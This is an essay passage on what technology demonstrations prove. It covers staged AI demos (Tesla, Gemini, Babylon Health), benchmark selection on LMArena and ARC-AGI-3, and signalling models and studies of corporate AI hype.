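Twenty-four projects are too few to separate the effects of the six attributes. Politicians are more likely to set a date for an ambitious, highly visible project, and ambitious projects tend to use less mature technology and more federal money. Baer and colleagues found that large projects with heavy federal funding were particularly prone to difficulty. If the same projects had all of these problems, we can't tell how much harm the deadline did by itself.

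Whether a project counted as a success was also partly a matter of judgement. Scottsdale, Arizona, tested a rubbish truck with a mechanical arm. The task force counted it among the seven diffusion successes, but the Office of Technology Assessment described its spread as piecemeal and disappointing because no manufacturer would sell it. Another of the seven was a plant in St. Louis that burned household waste for power. Other cities copied it, but St. Louis abandoned the project. Researchers who code such cases afterwards generally know how the projects turned out, and Baron and Hershey's experiments suggest that knowing the outcome makes the earlier decisions look better or worse than they were.

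Diffusion is a strange way to judge an experiment. A trial that persuades everyone not to buy a bad machine is useful, but it would count as a failure by this measure. People can also widely adopt a technology that isn't any good, as the demand for copies of Morgantown suggests.

*Across the "Second Valley of Death"*, Hart's later study of 53 US energy demonstrations that began between 2009 and 2011, complicates the finding about deadlines. Government funding for the projects had a fixed end date, which Hart considered an advantage. Hart also found that officials had become better at ending unsuccessful projects, although they still sometimes scaled up unproven technologies too quickly. A funding deadline can force a decision to stop a project, whereas a public opening date, by which the technology has to appear to work, makes stopping harder.

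There is better evidence that a focus on promotion can displace evaluation. *HUD Demonstration Programs* (1983), by Congress's auditors at GAO, reviewed 65 demonstrations that the housing department ran between 1974 and 1981. Officials evaluated all but three of the projects where they cared most about obtaining information, but only about half of those where information and promotion mattered equally. They were likely not to evaluate projects at all when promotion mattered most.

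This would be harmless if somebody had already shown that the promoted ideas worked, since an exemplary demonstration is supposed to come after the tests. The department sometimes followed that order, as in a project on cheaper house construction, where it held back publicity until it had evidence that the methods were effective. But in a project on local economic development, it began promoting the approach long before anyone had established that it worked. The auditors looked at only one department and relied on its officials to say what each project was for, but the pattern closely fits the task force's warning. GAO also noticed a tendency to publicise only successes, which makes it harder for other agencies to learn from the failures.

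Researchers still know little about demonstrations as a tool. Hasanefendic, Hoogstraaten and colleagues (2025) gathered the views of 47 specialists in *Sustainable energy experiments and demonstrations* and described their field's findings as fragmented, with little theory about how projects affect one another.

### Do demonstrations persuade people?

Public demonstrations seem to influence what other people do, so showing a technology too early could do more harm than wasting money. *Do Pilot and Demonstration Projects Work?* (2018), a working paper from the research network CESifo, estimates that pilots and demonstrations raised the adoption of green building technologies by 12% in the markets they affected. In a city where 50 developers would have used a technology anyway, that would mean about six more.

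The estimate is more convincing than a simple before-and-after comparison because it also compares places and technologies. Suppose adoption of a new kind of insulation rises in a city after a demonstration there. Part of the rise may be a national trend, so the researchers can subtract the change in cities that had no demonstration. The city may also be adopting green technologies in general faster than those cities, so they can subtract the difference in adoption growth for technologies that nobody demonstrated there. The remaining increase is more likely to be the effect of the demonstration.

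The researchers attribute some of this effect to builders learning from a neighbour's project what they would otherwise have to discover at their own expense. The extra adopters benefit from having seen the demonstration if the technology works, but if it doesn't, the demonstration has led people to adopt it who might otherwise have waited.

### When the trial site flatters the technology

Even a careful trial can mislead if its site is unusually favourable. The organisations that volunteer first are often the keenest and best prepared, so their results may be better than others can expect. Hunt Allcott documented this problem, called site selection bias, in 2015 for a programme to reduce household energy use, in which results from the early sites overstated the effects at later ones.

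Suppose ten hospitals might use a triage tool. It would cut waiting times by 12 minutes at four of them, where the staff are enthusiastic and the records are in good order, but by only 2 minutes at the other six. If the four enthusiastic hospitals run the pilots, the published result will be 12 minutes, twice the average across all ten, which is (4 × 12 + 6 × 2) / 10 = 6 minutes. This can happen even if each pilot is accurate about its own hospital. The same problem can affect pilots of AI in public services whenever the most willing offices go first.

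It also complicates RAND's advice to work with partners who propose a project and put their own money into it. Such partners have good reason to make the project succeed, and their willingness to pay is evidence that somebody needs the technology. But they are also likely to be the ones for whom it works best, so a successful demonstration with them may be weaker evidence of what will happen elsewhere.

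Morgantown was a poor guide to other places for a similar reason. About 17,000 of its 30,000 residents were students, and another 6,000 people worked for the university, so CRS thought their behaviour was unlikely to represent other American towns. The Office of Technology Assessment contrasts Morgantown with the express bus lanes on the Shirley Highway near Washington, DC. That project used ordinary buses on a busy commuter route, counted actual riders, and took place in conditions familiar to planners elsewhere. Although its technology was less spectacular than Morgantown's, it proved much more persuasive, and other cities adopted the idea.

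### DARPA's driverless vehicle

AI had a similar problem in the 1980s. In 1983 the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, began Strategic Computing, a large programme on machine intelligence. The Good Science Project's *The Autonomous Land Vehicle, Pilot's Associate, and Battle Management*, which draws on Roland and Shiman's history *Strategic Computing* (2002), describes how DARPA promoted the programme in Washington. DARPA's director, Robert Cooper, was willing to name specific machines that the research would contribute to. His colleague Robert Kahn thought this was rather futile, because nobody could know how the research would turn out. Cooper also knew that the work was uncertain, but he believed DARPA would not get a larger computing budget without such promises. This resembles the step from a general promise to a specific requirement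 that van Lente describes.

DARPA's Autonomous Land Vehicle was a truck-sized robot meant to drive itself. According to the National Academies' *Technology Development for Army Unmanned Ground Vehicles* (2002), DARPA wanted applications like this both to focus the research and to show military customers its value.

The contractor, Martin Marietta, built the vehicle in nine months. Its successor, Lockheed Martin, describes a test in which the vehicle used a roof camera to drive just over half a mile along a narrow road, then stopped in front of 80 military and academic officials. A team preparing for an event like that has good reason to concentrate on handling the road the visitors will see. A more general method of interpreting images could easily look worse at the demonstration, even if it might be more useful to the army later.

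The people involved remember the project fondly. FlightGlobal, reporting on a gathering for its 25th anniversary, called it successful despite a slow vehicle and electronics that engineers had to pack in dry ice. It probably did succeed as an experiment, because the half-mile drive showed that cameras and computers could steer a truck along a road. Since no soldier was relying on the vehicle, showing it early risked money and engineers' time but not lives. But the officials at the end of the road had seen only one drive on one road, with the vehicle's builders close at hand.

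## What does a successful AI demo prove?

A successful demo proves that a system did a task at least once, on the cases and in the conditions the audience saw. That can be important news if nobody knew the task was possible. But a buyer usually wants to know how often the system will succeed with ordinary users, and a demo may provide almost no information about that. How much it provides depends on who chose the cases, how many attempts the audience didn't see, and whether the system could have failed in public.

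### A train crash with a predictable result

In 1988 the sociologist Harry Collins used a train crash to explain the difference between an experiment and a display of virtuosity. On 17 July 1984, Britain's Central Electricity Generating Board ran a train at 100 miles per hour into a flask of the kind used to carry spent nuclear fuel. More than 300 reporters and photographers watched, and the flask survived. Afterwards the board's chairman, Walter Marshall, told the cameras that the public had not wanted to take the experts' word for it, and that if this didn't convince people, nothing would (Collins and Pinch 2002, *Crash!*).

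Investigators running an experiment don't know what will happen, and competent people may disagree about what the result means. In a display of virtuosity, the performers are already confident of the result and want an audience to see their mastery. The crash looked like an experiment but was closer to a display. *Smash Hit! Magnox Lesson for Today* (Tso, Vince and Young, 2007) describes the four-year engineering programme behind it. Engineers had already dropped a full-size flask and models as small as one-eighth scale, and had calculated roughly how the crash would go. The train threw the flask about 55 metres, broadly as predicted, and the pressure inside barely changed.

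The crash was also gentler on the flask than a less dramatic test, the nine-metre drop that regulations required. The peak force was 29 meganewtons in the crash and 75 in the drop. Viewers who came to trust the flask because of the crash had good reason to trust it, but most of the evidence came from work they hadn't seen. The crash was partly a show, but it also produced useful measurements.

Collins's distinction, like the one between experimental and exemplary demonstrations, concerns what the organisers are trying to do. It also helps explain why audiences misjudge what they see. People far from the work don't know about the choices that made the result predictable, so they think they are watching a test that could easily have failed.

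In *Machine learning, social learning and the governance of self-driving cars*, Stilgoe describes DARPA's robot races as "genuine public experiments". In 2004, the best car completed just 7 miles of a 150-mile desert course. Companies kept closer control of their later tests. In 2015, the supplier Delphi sent a car 3,400 miles from San Francisco to New York and told the US Senate that it had driven without human input 99% of the time. If the other 1% was spread evenly over the route, a person drove for 34 miles. Those miles matter most to a regulator, but the 99% figure doesn't show what went wrong in them.

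### Rehearsal

Sociologist Claude Rosental watched demos at a 2020 investment conference in Jerusalem and describes one in *Tech* (2023), edited by Eckel, Ernst and Schröter. A start-up had turned a Wi-Fi box into a radar that could detect an old person falling at home. Its chief executive introduced "John", an 80-year-old played by a young-looking actor, who walked to a sofa, sat down, stood up and fell over. Screens showed a red dot following John's movements, then an alert to his son and a call for an ambulance. The demo took just over three minutes of a nearly eleven-minute presentation.

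The audience learned that the box could apparently recognise one planned fall on one stage, but not how often it would miss a real fall or mistake something else for one. As an invented example, if the box wrongly reported a fall once in every 500 times somebody sat down, a person who sat down 20 times a day would get an unnecessary ambulance about every 25 days. A three-minute demo would almost never reveal the problem.

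Rosental thinks demos serve other purposes besides proof. At the conference, they gave investors and entrepreneurs a reason to meet, journalists something to film, and politicians a chance to associate themselves with progress. All of them could get what they came for without finding out how reliable the radar was.

Wally Smith, who interviewed experienced software demonstrators and members of their audiences, calls demos a "theatre of use" because the demonstrator acts out somebody using the product. Smith found that demonstrators can mislead by simulating functions that don't exist yet, exaggerating ones that do, following a path through the software that happens to work, or manipulating how credible they seem. Not all of this is dishonest, since audiences don't expect a presenter to dwell on error messages. Some developers are open about a demo's purpose. Wagner and Capucciati (1996),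 in *Demo or Die*, describe a demo they designed for the software company SunSoft as "primarily a marketing tool, not a product".

### How many failures can a perfect demo hide?

Suppose a vendor runs the triage tool on 20 patients in front of the hospital's board and it makes no mistakes. If the tool fails on a proportion *f* of patients, the chance of 20 successes in a row is (1 − *f*)²⁰. The largest failure rate compatible with this result at 95% confidence is the one that makes that chance 5%:

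(1 − *f*)²⁰ = 0.05, so *f* = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 0.14.

A tool that fails on 14% of patients would pass a demo like this about one time in 20. In a department that sees 200 patients a day, it would make about 28 mistakes a day. To bring the upper limit on the failure rate below 1%, the vendor would need 299 successes in a row.

This calculation assumes that every run has the same chance of failure, that the runs are independent, and that the vendor has reported all of them. It also assumes that the 20 patients are a fair sample of those the tool will be used on, which is rarely true of a demo. If the vendor picked patients it knew the tool could handle, 20 successes put no limit on the failure rate for other patients. If it used the same record 20 times, the board has learned little more than it would have from one run.

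A recorded demo can be even weaker evidence because the audience may see only the best attempt. A system that succeeds half the time will produce at least one perfect take in ten tries with probability

1 − 0.5¹⁰ ≈ 0.999, or 99.9%.

This assumes that the attempts are independent and that the team can discard the failures. Retakes help less if the system always fails for the same reason, such as a junction it cannot handle, but the team can then choose another route.

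Editing can also hide how often a system fails. If a demo has six steps and the system has an even chance of completing each one, it will complete all six in one of every 64 attempts on average. A team that records ten uncut attempts has about a 15% chance of getting a perfect one. If the team instead films each step up to ten times and joins the best takes, the chance of a perfect video rises to 99.4%. A continuous recording is therefore much better evidence than an edited one, even if all the footage in both is real.

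### Tesla's self-driving video

In October 2016, Tesla released a video of a Model X driving on streets and a highway, then parking. The opening text said that the person in the driver's seat was there only for legal reasons and the car was driving itself. Chief executive Elon Musk promoted the video with the words "Tesla drives itself".

In 2021 the New York Times, citing anonymous sources, reported that engineers had mapped the route in advance and that a car had crashed during the shoot. Ashok Elluswamy, Tesla's director of Autopilot software, confirmed this under oath in 2022, in a lawsuit over a driver's death. *Tesla video promoting self-driving was staged, engineer testifies*, a Reuters story published by KSL, reports his testimony that the team made the video at Musk's request, using three-dimensional mapping of a set route between Menlo Park and Palo Alto. He also said that drivers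 had taken control during test runs, and that a car with nobody inside had hit a fence in Tesla's car park while trying to park.

Elluswamy said the video was meant to show what was possible to build, not what customers could buy in 2016. That is a legitimate purpose for a demo, but the on-screen text was in the present tense, and viewers had no way to know about the map or the failed runs. Musk had also said that a Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017, but the trip had not happened by then.

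Tesla's instructions, which told drivers to keep their hands on the wheel, were more cautious than its advertising. The National Transportation Safety Board attributed the fatal crash in the lawsuit to the driver's distraction and the limitations of Autopilot, and criticised the way Tesla's system monitored drivers' attention. There is no evidence that the driver relied on the video. Still, a video like this could encourage people to trust a system more than they should.

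### Google's Gemini video

Google's *Hands-on with Gemini*, from December 2023, seemed to show its new AI model watching a person's hands and chatting about what it saw. It commented on a drawing as the person added lines and explained a trick with a disappearing coin. In fact, Google had given the model still images and typed prompts, and the model had replied in text. *Google's Multimodal Challenger*, an account from DeepLearning.AI, says the video also left out some prompts. In the video, Gemini recognises a game of rock, paper, scissors from hand movements, but the omitted prompt, which appears in Google's *How it's Made* (2023), includes an important hint that the person is playing a game.

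This came out within days, partly because Google had published that account of its method. Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson asked the company about the video and reported the answer. KSL's *Is Google's Gemini AI sizzle reel a little too good to be true?* reports that a note under the video said only that Google had reduced delays and shortened the model's answers. A viewer could read that and still believe the conversation was spoken.

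Sissie Hsiao, a Google vice president, called the video "completely real", according to Fortune (2023), because the prompts and responses were real. That is a narrower claim than most viewers would have taken from the video. The Decoder (2023) points out that Gemini could interpret images. But Google had not shown that the model could do so quickly, from moving pictures, and without someone choosing the important frames. A company that wanted to help blind people cross the road would have needed those abilities.

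### Babylon Health's exam

Babylon Health, a London company, had an app that asked people about their symptoms and advised them what to do. In June 2018 it announced at a public event that its AI had scored 81% on a sample of questions from the exam that British doctors take to become general practitioners (GPs), compared with an average pass mark of 72%. Digital Health News' *Babylon Health says AI abilities 'on par with human doctors'* (2018) reported that chief executive Ali Parsa called the results "phenomenal". Babylon was already working with the National Health Service, so the event also promoted a business open to patients.

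The exam questions came from public sources, according to *Medical AI platform claims to be able to match actual doctors* (Bicheno, 2018). Even a perfectly representative sample would have been a weaker test of a program than of a trainee doctor. The exam is a reasonable test of trainees because they have already spent years with patients, and its questions cover only part of what they have learned. A program that gets the same score may have none of the rest. The GPs' professional body insisted that no app could do a trained doctor's work, according to *'High-performing' cyberdoc puts British GPs on defensive* (Jackson, 2018), though GPs had an interest in the answer.

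Babylon had also compared its AI with seven doctors on 100 invented cases. Scientific Computing World reports that the AI was accurate 80% of the time and the doctors between 64% and 94%. The AI's advice was safe in 97% of cases, against an average of 93.1% for the doctors. If that means three unsafe answers in 100, the calculation above, adjusted for three failures, puts the upper limit on the AI's rate of unsafe advice at about 7.6%. The doctors' average rate was 6.9%, so the AI's apparent advantage could have been luck. Some coverage confused the two tests, including AI Business' *Doctors In Uproar As Babylon Claim AI Bot Outperforms GPs* (2018), which gave the 80% from the invented cases as the exam score.

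In a November 2018 Lancet paper, *Safety of patient-facing digital symptom checkers*, Hamish Fraser, Enrico Coiera and David Wong examined Babylon's comparison of its AI with doctors. Doctors had entered the symptoms, although the app was for patients. Babylon had not tested whether the differences were statistically significant, and one doctor's poor results had skewed the comparison in the AI's favour. Fraser and his colleagues concluded that the study did not convincingly show that the system would do better than doctors in any realistic situation, and that it might do much worse.

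David Watkins, a hospital cancer specialist, had been posting examples of what looked like dangerous advice from Babylon's app. In one, the app told a woman who smoked and had sudden chest pain about panic attacks, but warned a man with the same symptoms of a possible heart attack. Babylon replied in 2020 that Watkins had run about 2,400 tests and raised fewer than 100 concerns, 20 of which its own reviewers found to be genuine errors. Because he was looking for faults, these numbers don't give a failure rate for ordinary patients. But looking for faults is a sensible way to test a medical product, and the opposite of choosing cases for a stage demo. Later that year, the UK's medicines regulator wrote to Watkins that it shared his concerns.

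Babylon listed on the New York Stock Exchange in 2021 at a valuation of about $4.2 billion. In August 2023 its American business closed and its British business went into administration, a form of insolvency. The collapse is weak evidence against the triage software, because Babylon had lost large sums on contracts to care for American patients. But the software was meant for worried people describing their own symptoms, and neither an exam nor cases typed in by doctors could validate it for that use.

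### When a benchmark is a display

A benchmark, a standard set of tasks for comparing AI models, should be harder to stage than a video because the questions are the same for every model. But developers still choose what to enter and how to run it.

In April 2025 Meta announced its Llama 4 models and advertised a score that put it second on LMArena, a public leaderboard where people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the one they prefer. The score belonged to an experimental version that Meta had tuned for conversation. The version people could download came 32nd when LMArena tested it. Meta had mentioned in its announcement that the score came from the experimental version, but LMArena said Meta should have made this clearer, and LMArena changed its own rules.

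Meta had also tested 27 versions privately on LMArena before the launch, according to *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025). Picking the version with the best score is like choosing the best take of a video. If 27 equally good models were scored with random errors that had a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest score would be about 20 points too high on average. LMArena disputed parts of the study. Private tests are a normal way to improve a model, but the best score is misleading when a developer publishes it without disclosing how many others there were.

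OpenAI's November 2026 result on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark that tests reasoning in unfamiliar game-like environments, was more open. ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, verified that GPT-6.2 Astra was the first model to score 100%, in a setup adapted for OpenAI's models. In the standard setup, it scored 70.3%. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz quotes ARC Prize's figures in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026).

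A setup is the software around a model, which may control how the model receives a task, what it can remember and how it makes a move. Adapting the setup is legitimate, since customers also use models inside other software and want to know what a model can do when that software suits it. Anyone who read both of Astra's scores could see what had changed. But Astra gained almost 30 points without becoming any more capable, and the headline depends on which score a writer chooses. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% in the standard setup, according to Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (November 2026). A writer who compares Astra's 100% with that 79% would put Astra first, although Fable leads when both models use the standard setup.

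For a hospital or a bank, the most relevant result is the one from the setup closest to its own. If it has engineers who can adapt the software to the model, the higher figure may be more relevant, at least for similar tasks. If it plans to use the model as supplied, it should expect a result closer to the lower figure.

### What demos are good for

One success is enough to refute the claim that something is impossible. The self-driving vehicles at DARPA's 2007 event were slow and kept crashing, but they changed people's idea of what could be done, according to a summary of a lecture by Stilgoe published by BOKU (2019), a university in Vienna. Engineers from the teams later led commercial projects. Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020.

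Even a heavily staged demo can be an accurate forecast. When Steve Jobs introduced the iPhone in January 2007, the prototype kept crashing. Fred Vogelstein's *And Then Steve Said, 'Let There Be an iPhone'* (2013) describes the "golden path" engineers worked out, an order of tasks that the phone could usually complete. Apple was selling a working phone less than six months later. Google also delivered what its Gemini video showed, though it took longer. By 2025 people could point a phone's camera at something and talk to Gemini about it in real time.

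A demo is also better evidence when someone is trying to make the system fail. In 2016, Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo played five public games of Go against Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, winning four and losing one. DeepMind could not choose Lee's moves or replay a bad game, so the audience saw a weakness as well as great skill.

But people tend to remember the demos that came true, and judging demos by those alone would be a mistake. General Motors showed a film of a self-driving car at a motor show in 1956. As Stilgoe notes, such cars then remained "only 20 years away" for decades. The film correctly showed what engineers would eventually build, but it could not have helped anyone decide whether to order one.

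## Who gains from announcing AI before it works?

A staged demo is useful only if the audience cannot tell it from a demo of a working system, and the same is true of announcements and launches. Economists call this kind of problem signalling, and their theory helps explain why a sensible manager might deploy an AI system that they expect to fail.

### When is a signal worth believing?

In *Job Market Signaling* (1973), the economist Michael Spence considered employers who cannot tell good workers from poor ones before hiring them. In a simple example, a poor worker is worth 1 to an employer and a good worker is worth 2. Education does not make anyone more productive, but poor workers find it harder, so an amount *y* of education costs them *y* but costs good workers only *y*/2.

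Suppose employers pay 2 to anyone with an education of 1.5, and 1 to everybody else. That education costs a less able worker 1.5, leaving 0.5, so they do better by not studying and earning 1. It costs a more able worker only 0.75, leaving 1.25, so they do better by studying. Employers are therefore right to treat education as a sign of ability, even though it taught nobody anything useful. If employers asked for an education of only 0.5, less able workers would study too, and employers could no longer use education to judge ability.

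A signal is informative only if it is so much harder for weak candidates to send than for strong ones that the weak don't copy it. Statements about AI usually fail this test. A chief executive can mention AI in a speech about as easily whether the company has fifty AI engineers or none.

Audiences could discourage false claims by checking them, but checking is hard. Wen and Guo (2026), in *Talk, Walk, and Market Response*, apply Spence's theory to AI and point out that a company's ability depends on its algorithms, data and staff skill, which outsiders can't easily inspect. Ju (2025), in *Caught up in the AI rat race*, adds that companies have a lot of freedom in how they use the term "AI" because it is vague and the technology changes quickly. Hiring an auditor may not settle whether a claim is true. According to Dhanorkar (2026), in *Allbirds' 600% stock surge says a lot about how 'AI washing'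 became...*, one auditor might test a system extensively while another reads the company's documents and accepts its explanations.

Fines and lawsuits can make lying more expensive, but a vague claim is hard to prove false. For example, "We are putting AI at the heart of patient care" could describe almost any hospital.

### Why a launch is more convincing than a statement

A live deployment is harder to fake. The organisation has to buy or build something, connect it to its records, train its staff and let other people use it. A weak system is also more likely to fail in front of those people, so an organisation with a weak system can expect to lose more from a launch than one with a strong system. This is the difference Spence's theory requires. An audience has good reason to be more impressed by a hospital that uses a triage tool than by one with an AI strategy.

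A launch is better evidence than an announcement only if somebody notices when the system fails. A company will hear within a day if its chatbot tells customers that their flights are free. But if a triage tool ranks patients slightly worse than the nurses did, some patients may wait too long, and years may pass before anyone connects their deaths with the tool. Launching a poor system then does the hospital little more harm than launching a good one. The launch is therefore hardly better evidence than a press release, though donors and journalists may continue to treat it as proof.

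Early deployment should therefore be most tempting where outsiders can see that a system is in use but can't see how well it works.

### Why launching an unready system can pay

A small calculation makes the incentive clearer. All the numbers in it are invented. A manager can deploy an AI system now or test it first. It has a probability of 0.3 of working, and is worth 10 if it does. Announcing it now, while everyone is talking about AI, brings 8. A public failure costs 40. However, half of failures stay hidden, and the manager bears only half the loss from the rest, because colleagues, shareholders or a successor bear the other half. Deploying now is worth

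8 + 0.3 × 10 − 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 40 = 8 + 3 − 7 = 4.

Testing first costs 1. Suppose the test shows for certain whether the system works, so the manager deploys it only if it does. By the time the test is finished, people have lost interest, so the announcement brings nothing. Testing first is therefore worth 0.3 × 10 − 1 = 2, and the manager does better by deploying now, although the system will probably fail.

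| The manager's choice | Gain from announcing | Expected value of a working system | Expected cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deploy now | 8 | 3 | 7 | 4 |
| Test first | 0 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Deploy now, with no gain from announcing | 0 | 3 | 7 | −4 |
| Deploy now, with every failure public and its cost fully borne | 8 | 3 | 28 | −17 |

If failure does four times as much harm as success does good, a launch is justified only when the chance of success is above 80%. Here it is 30%, so the launch is premature. The manager who decides to launch still stands to gain from it, and isn't being irrational or even especially reckless.

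Fairly small changes can reverse the decision. If two-thirds of failures became public instead of half, the expected cost of deploying now would rise from 7 to about 9.3. The total value of deploying now would then fall to about 1.7, slightly less than the value of testing first.

If the manager could still collect the 8 after a successful test, testing first would be worth 0.3 × (10 + 8) − 1 = 4.4, more than an immediate launch. Signalling value leads to early deployment in this example only because it disappears if the manager waits. Hype creates this pressure to launch early when it convinces people that the first organisations to act will get all the credit.

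A manager who gains nothing from the announcement might also deploy before testing. If they mistakenly believed the chance of success was 95%, they would expect 9.5 − 0.5 = 9 from deploying now and 8.5 from testing first. The gain of 8 could also come partly from winning customers before a rival launches. An outsider would see the same premature launch in each case.

### What companies gained from earlier fashions

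Evidence that organisations profit from looking modern long predates the AI boom. In *What Bandwagons Bring*, Staw and Epstein (2000) studied 100 of the largest US industrial companies in the 1990s, when total quality management, self-managed teams and employee empowerment were fashionable. They counted press articles linking each company with these techniques and adjusted the count for company size. They used other researchers' interviews with managers to identify which companies were actually using total quality management, and by that standard 36 of the 100 had made serious efforts.

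Companies that the press linked with fashionable techniques did no better financially over periods of up to five years. But in Fortune magazine's annual survey, executives and financial analysts admired these companies more and rated them as more innovative and better managed. The differences in ratings remained after Staw and Epstein controlled for the companies' size and financial results. The companies' chief executives also received higher salaries and bonuses.

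Long-term pay, such as share options, did not rise. Staw and Epstein point out that long-term pay usually depends on results, whereas a board can raise a salary simply because it has confidence in the chief executive. Similarly, fashionable companies in the survey were rated no higher for financial soundness or their use of assets, which analysts could check in the accounts. They did best on qualities that were hard to verify, as signalling theory would predict.

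Companies that had actually implemented total quality management also gained in reputation, by about 0.35 points over four years, when the average score was 6.67. Publicity brought a further gain, so both practice and appearances counted. Staw and Epstein caution that they can't tell whether executives adopted the techniques for the rewards or merely happened to receive them. Company-wide profits may also be too crude a measure to show improvements such as fewer defective products.

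Ping Wang's *Chasing the Hottest IT* (2010) found something similar in computing. The study (summarised in MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Surprising Impact of Fashions in Information Technology*) followed 109 large companies over a decade and covered eight once-fashionable technologies, including e-commerce, data warehouses and customer relationship software. When the press mentioned a company more often alongside a technology on the rise, the company scored higher for reputation the following year, even if it had not invested in the technology. Its executives also earned more, but its performance did not improve.

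A 1% increase in mentions was associated with a 0.52% increase in the reputation score. The direction of the effect is more believable than its size, because that ratio can't hold for large changes. A company that scored 7 out of 10 would pass 10 by doubling its mentions.

The companies that actually invested in fashionable technology performed worse in the short term but better in the long term, which suggests that following a fashion isn't only for show. A company might buy customer software because everyone else is buying it, struggle with it for two years, and then find that its staff have learned to use it well. The result gives some support to the argument that early adoption is a way to learn. But the companies in the sample were large enough to afford a few bad years, and their early losses were financial.

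### What companies gain by talking about AI

Li (2025), in *AI Washing*, compares what US companies said about AI with what they did about it. The sample covers 721 companies from 2016 to mid-2024 and leaves out the technology industry, so it consists mainly of companies that might use AI rather than sell it. Li measured talk by counting AI terms in managers' prepared quarterly remarks to investors, using ChatGPT to keep only statements about current investment in the company's own AI. Li measured action by estimating the share of jobs that involved AI from employees' online résumés.

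Companies that talked more about AI also tended to hire more AI staff, mostly because large, well-funded companies did more of both. When Li compared each company with itself over time, an increase in talk about AI did not predict an increase in AI hiring over the next two years, though it had before 2019.

This is weaker evidence of exaggeration than it appears. Li kept only statements about current investment, and an honest company might hire its AI team before describing it to investors, in which case its statements wouldn't predict further hiring. A company can also make good use of AI bought from a supplier without hiring specialists. Li tried to exclude statements about outside suppliers, but this depended on ChatGPT classifying them correctly.

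Investors responded to the talk. An increase of one standard deviation in AI talk, which is only a few extra AI terms in a 3,000-word presentation, went with a share price gain about 0.25 percentage points above the market's in the three days around a company's results. For a company worth $4 billion, that is $10 million. Li's text gives the gain as 0.25 basis points, a hundredth of that size. This looks like a slip, because on that scale even a large earnings surprise would barely move a share price. Hiring AI staff had no detectable effect in those three days.

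Li concludes that over longer periods only real investment in AI is associated with better returns. The detailed results are less clear-cut, because talk about AI was still associated with slightly higher returns up to a year later, though the estimates became less certain. The exception was companies that talked about AI but employed no AI staff in the following four quarters. Their early advantage had gone after 270 days, and the estimated effect of talk was slightly negative.

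Li suggests that investors eventually see through empty talk. They may, but Li could identify the companies responsible only in hindsight, from what they did during much the same months in which their shares lagged. A company whose sales collapse will probably cancel its hiring plans, and its shares will fall too. It would look as if investors had seen through the company, even if it had been sincere.

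The most direct evidence on incentives concerns chief executives' pay. Li compared companies whose chief executives had the most to gain from a higher share price with those whose chief executives had the least. After the release of ChatGPT, talk about AI rose by about 0.9 standard deviations more in the first group, with little or no matching rise in AI hiring. The two groups had not been diverging beforehand. This fits the idea that executives talk up AI because they benefit financially. But executives with large shareholdings may also be founders or enthusiasts who expected more from ChatGPT than others did.

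Funds that specialise in AI were less easily swayed by talk. More of them held a company's shares when it employed more AI staff, but talking about AI without then hiring for it made almost no difference. Companies seem to gain from empty talk only when their audience doesn't check it.

Wen and Guo found a similar pattern in China, among about 2,300 companies outside finance and information technology between 2018 and mid-2025. They combined the frequency of AI terms with a score from an AI model, which judged whether the pictures in a company's reports and slides supported the text. Diagrams of real systems with performance figures raised the score, while stock images lowered it. Again, when a company talked more than usual, its later investment did not rise, and it fell slightly among companies that had trouble raising money. Talk was associated with a gain of a little over 1% in the days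 around an announcement, but companies that talked a lot and invested little did markedly worse over the next 180 days.

These results have some of the same problems as Li's. Wen and Guo also identify exaggeration partly by what a company did in the following year. Their measure of investment isn't specific to AI, because it includes all research salaries and much ordinary software. They also describe the starting point for the share-price results once as the date on which the media or a regulator first accused a company of exaggerating, and once as the date of the company's results. The difference matters because a fall after a public accusation would be unsurprising, while a fall without one would be better evidence that investors had noticed the exaggeration themselves.

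In their most revealing test, Wen and Guo found that the companies that exaggerated about AI had also been unusually keen to mention blockchain and the metaverse between 2017 and 2021, and they found no sign that these companies had built businesses in either. Sincere optimism about AI can't easily explain that. Sincere enthusiasm for every new technology could, and some managements presumably have it, but investors would be wise to discount their announcements just as heavily.

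### Pressure from rivals

Competition could make companies say less about AI, because anything they reveal may help a rival. Ju tested this with data on 3,862 US companies from 2011 to 2023. Ju ranked each company against its closest competitors on how much it said about its AI investment and on the share of its employees with AI skills. A company near the top of the first ranking and near the bottom of the second was probably exaggerating. Ju measured competitive pressure by comparing rivals' research spending with the company's own.

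Companies under more pressure exaggerated more. An increase of one standard deviation in pressure widened the gap between the two rankings by 0.78 places out of ten, a modest effect. To test whether the pressure caused the exaggeration, Ju looked at tax credits that made research cheaper for a company's rivals in other states. The credits gave rivals a reason to spend more without directly affecting the company's own research, and they led the company to exaggerate more.

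Companies under pressure also invested more in AI, but their claims grew faster than their investment. This makes it hard to tell real efforts to compete from efforts to look competitive. A company that has fallen behind may overstate its progress to attract the money it needs to catch up, and may intend to make the claim true later.

Comparing claims with staff in the same year avoids one weakness of Li's study, since a company that hires first and talks afterwards won't look dishonest. But Ju's measure ranks companies against each other, so it can't show how common exaggeration is overall. The staff figures come from LinkedIn profiles, where employees may inflate their skills. Ju points out that this would make companies look more capable than they are and so hide some of the exaggeration.

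A later abstract of *Caught up in the AI rat race* reports that companies that overstated their AI attracted more capital than accurate ones but ran less efficiently. It also reports that the effect of pressure vanished where companies were particularly worried about giving information away. This suggests another reason why talk is a poor signal. A company has something to lose by describing its AI in detail only if that AI is worth copying. Talking may therefore hurt strong companies more than weak ones, which is the opposite of what Spence's theory requires.

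### Allbirds

The average effects in these studies are small, but the reward for a single announcement can be very large. In April 2026 Allbirds, a struggling maker of wool trainers, announced that it would become an AI company. Dhanorkar calls the announcement vague and reports that the share price rose by 600%. Constantin (2026), in *Allbirds renames itself Smartbird in AI pivot*, reports that the company took its new name in June. It had hired a new chief executive and doubled its financing to $100 million, but it did not yet have any customers or data centres.

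Shareholders who sold during the surge keep their gains whatever Smartbird goes on to build. But this isn't premature deployment, since the company had nothing to deploy, and it may not be AI washing either. Allbirds said openly it was changing its business, and new companies often raise money before they have customers. Buyers may have been betting that others would pay even more for the shares, in which case the price is weak evidence of what anybody believed about the company's AI.

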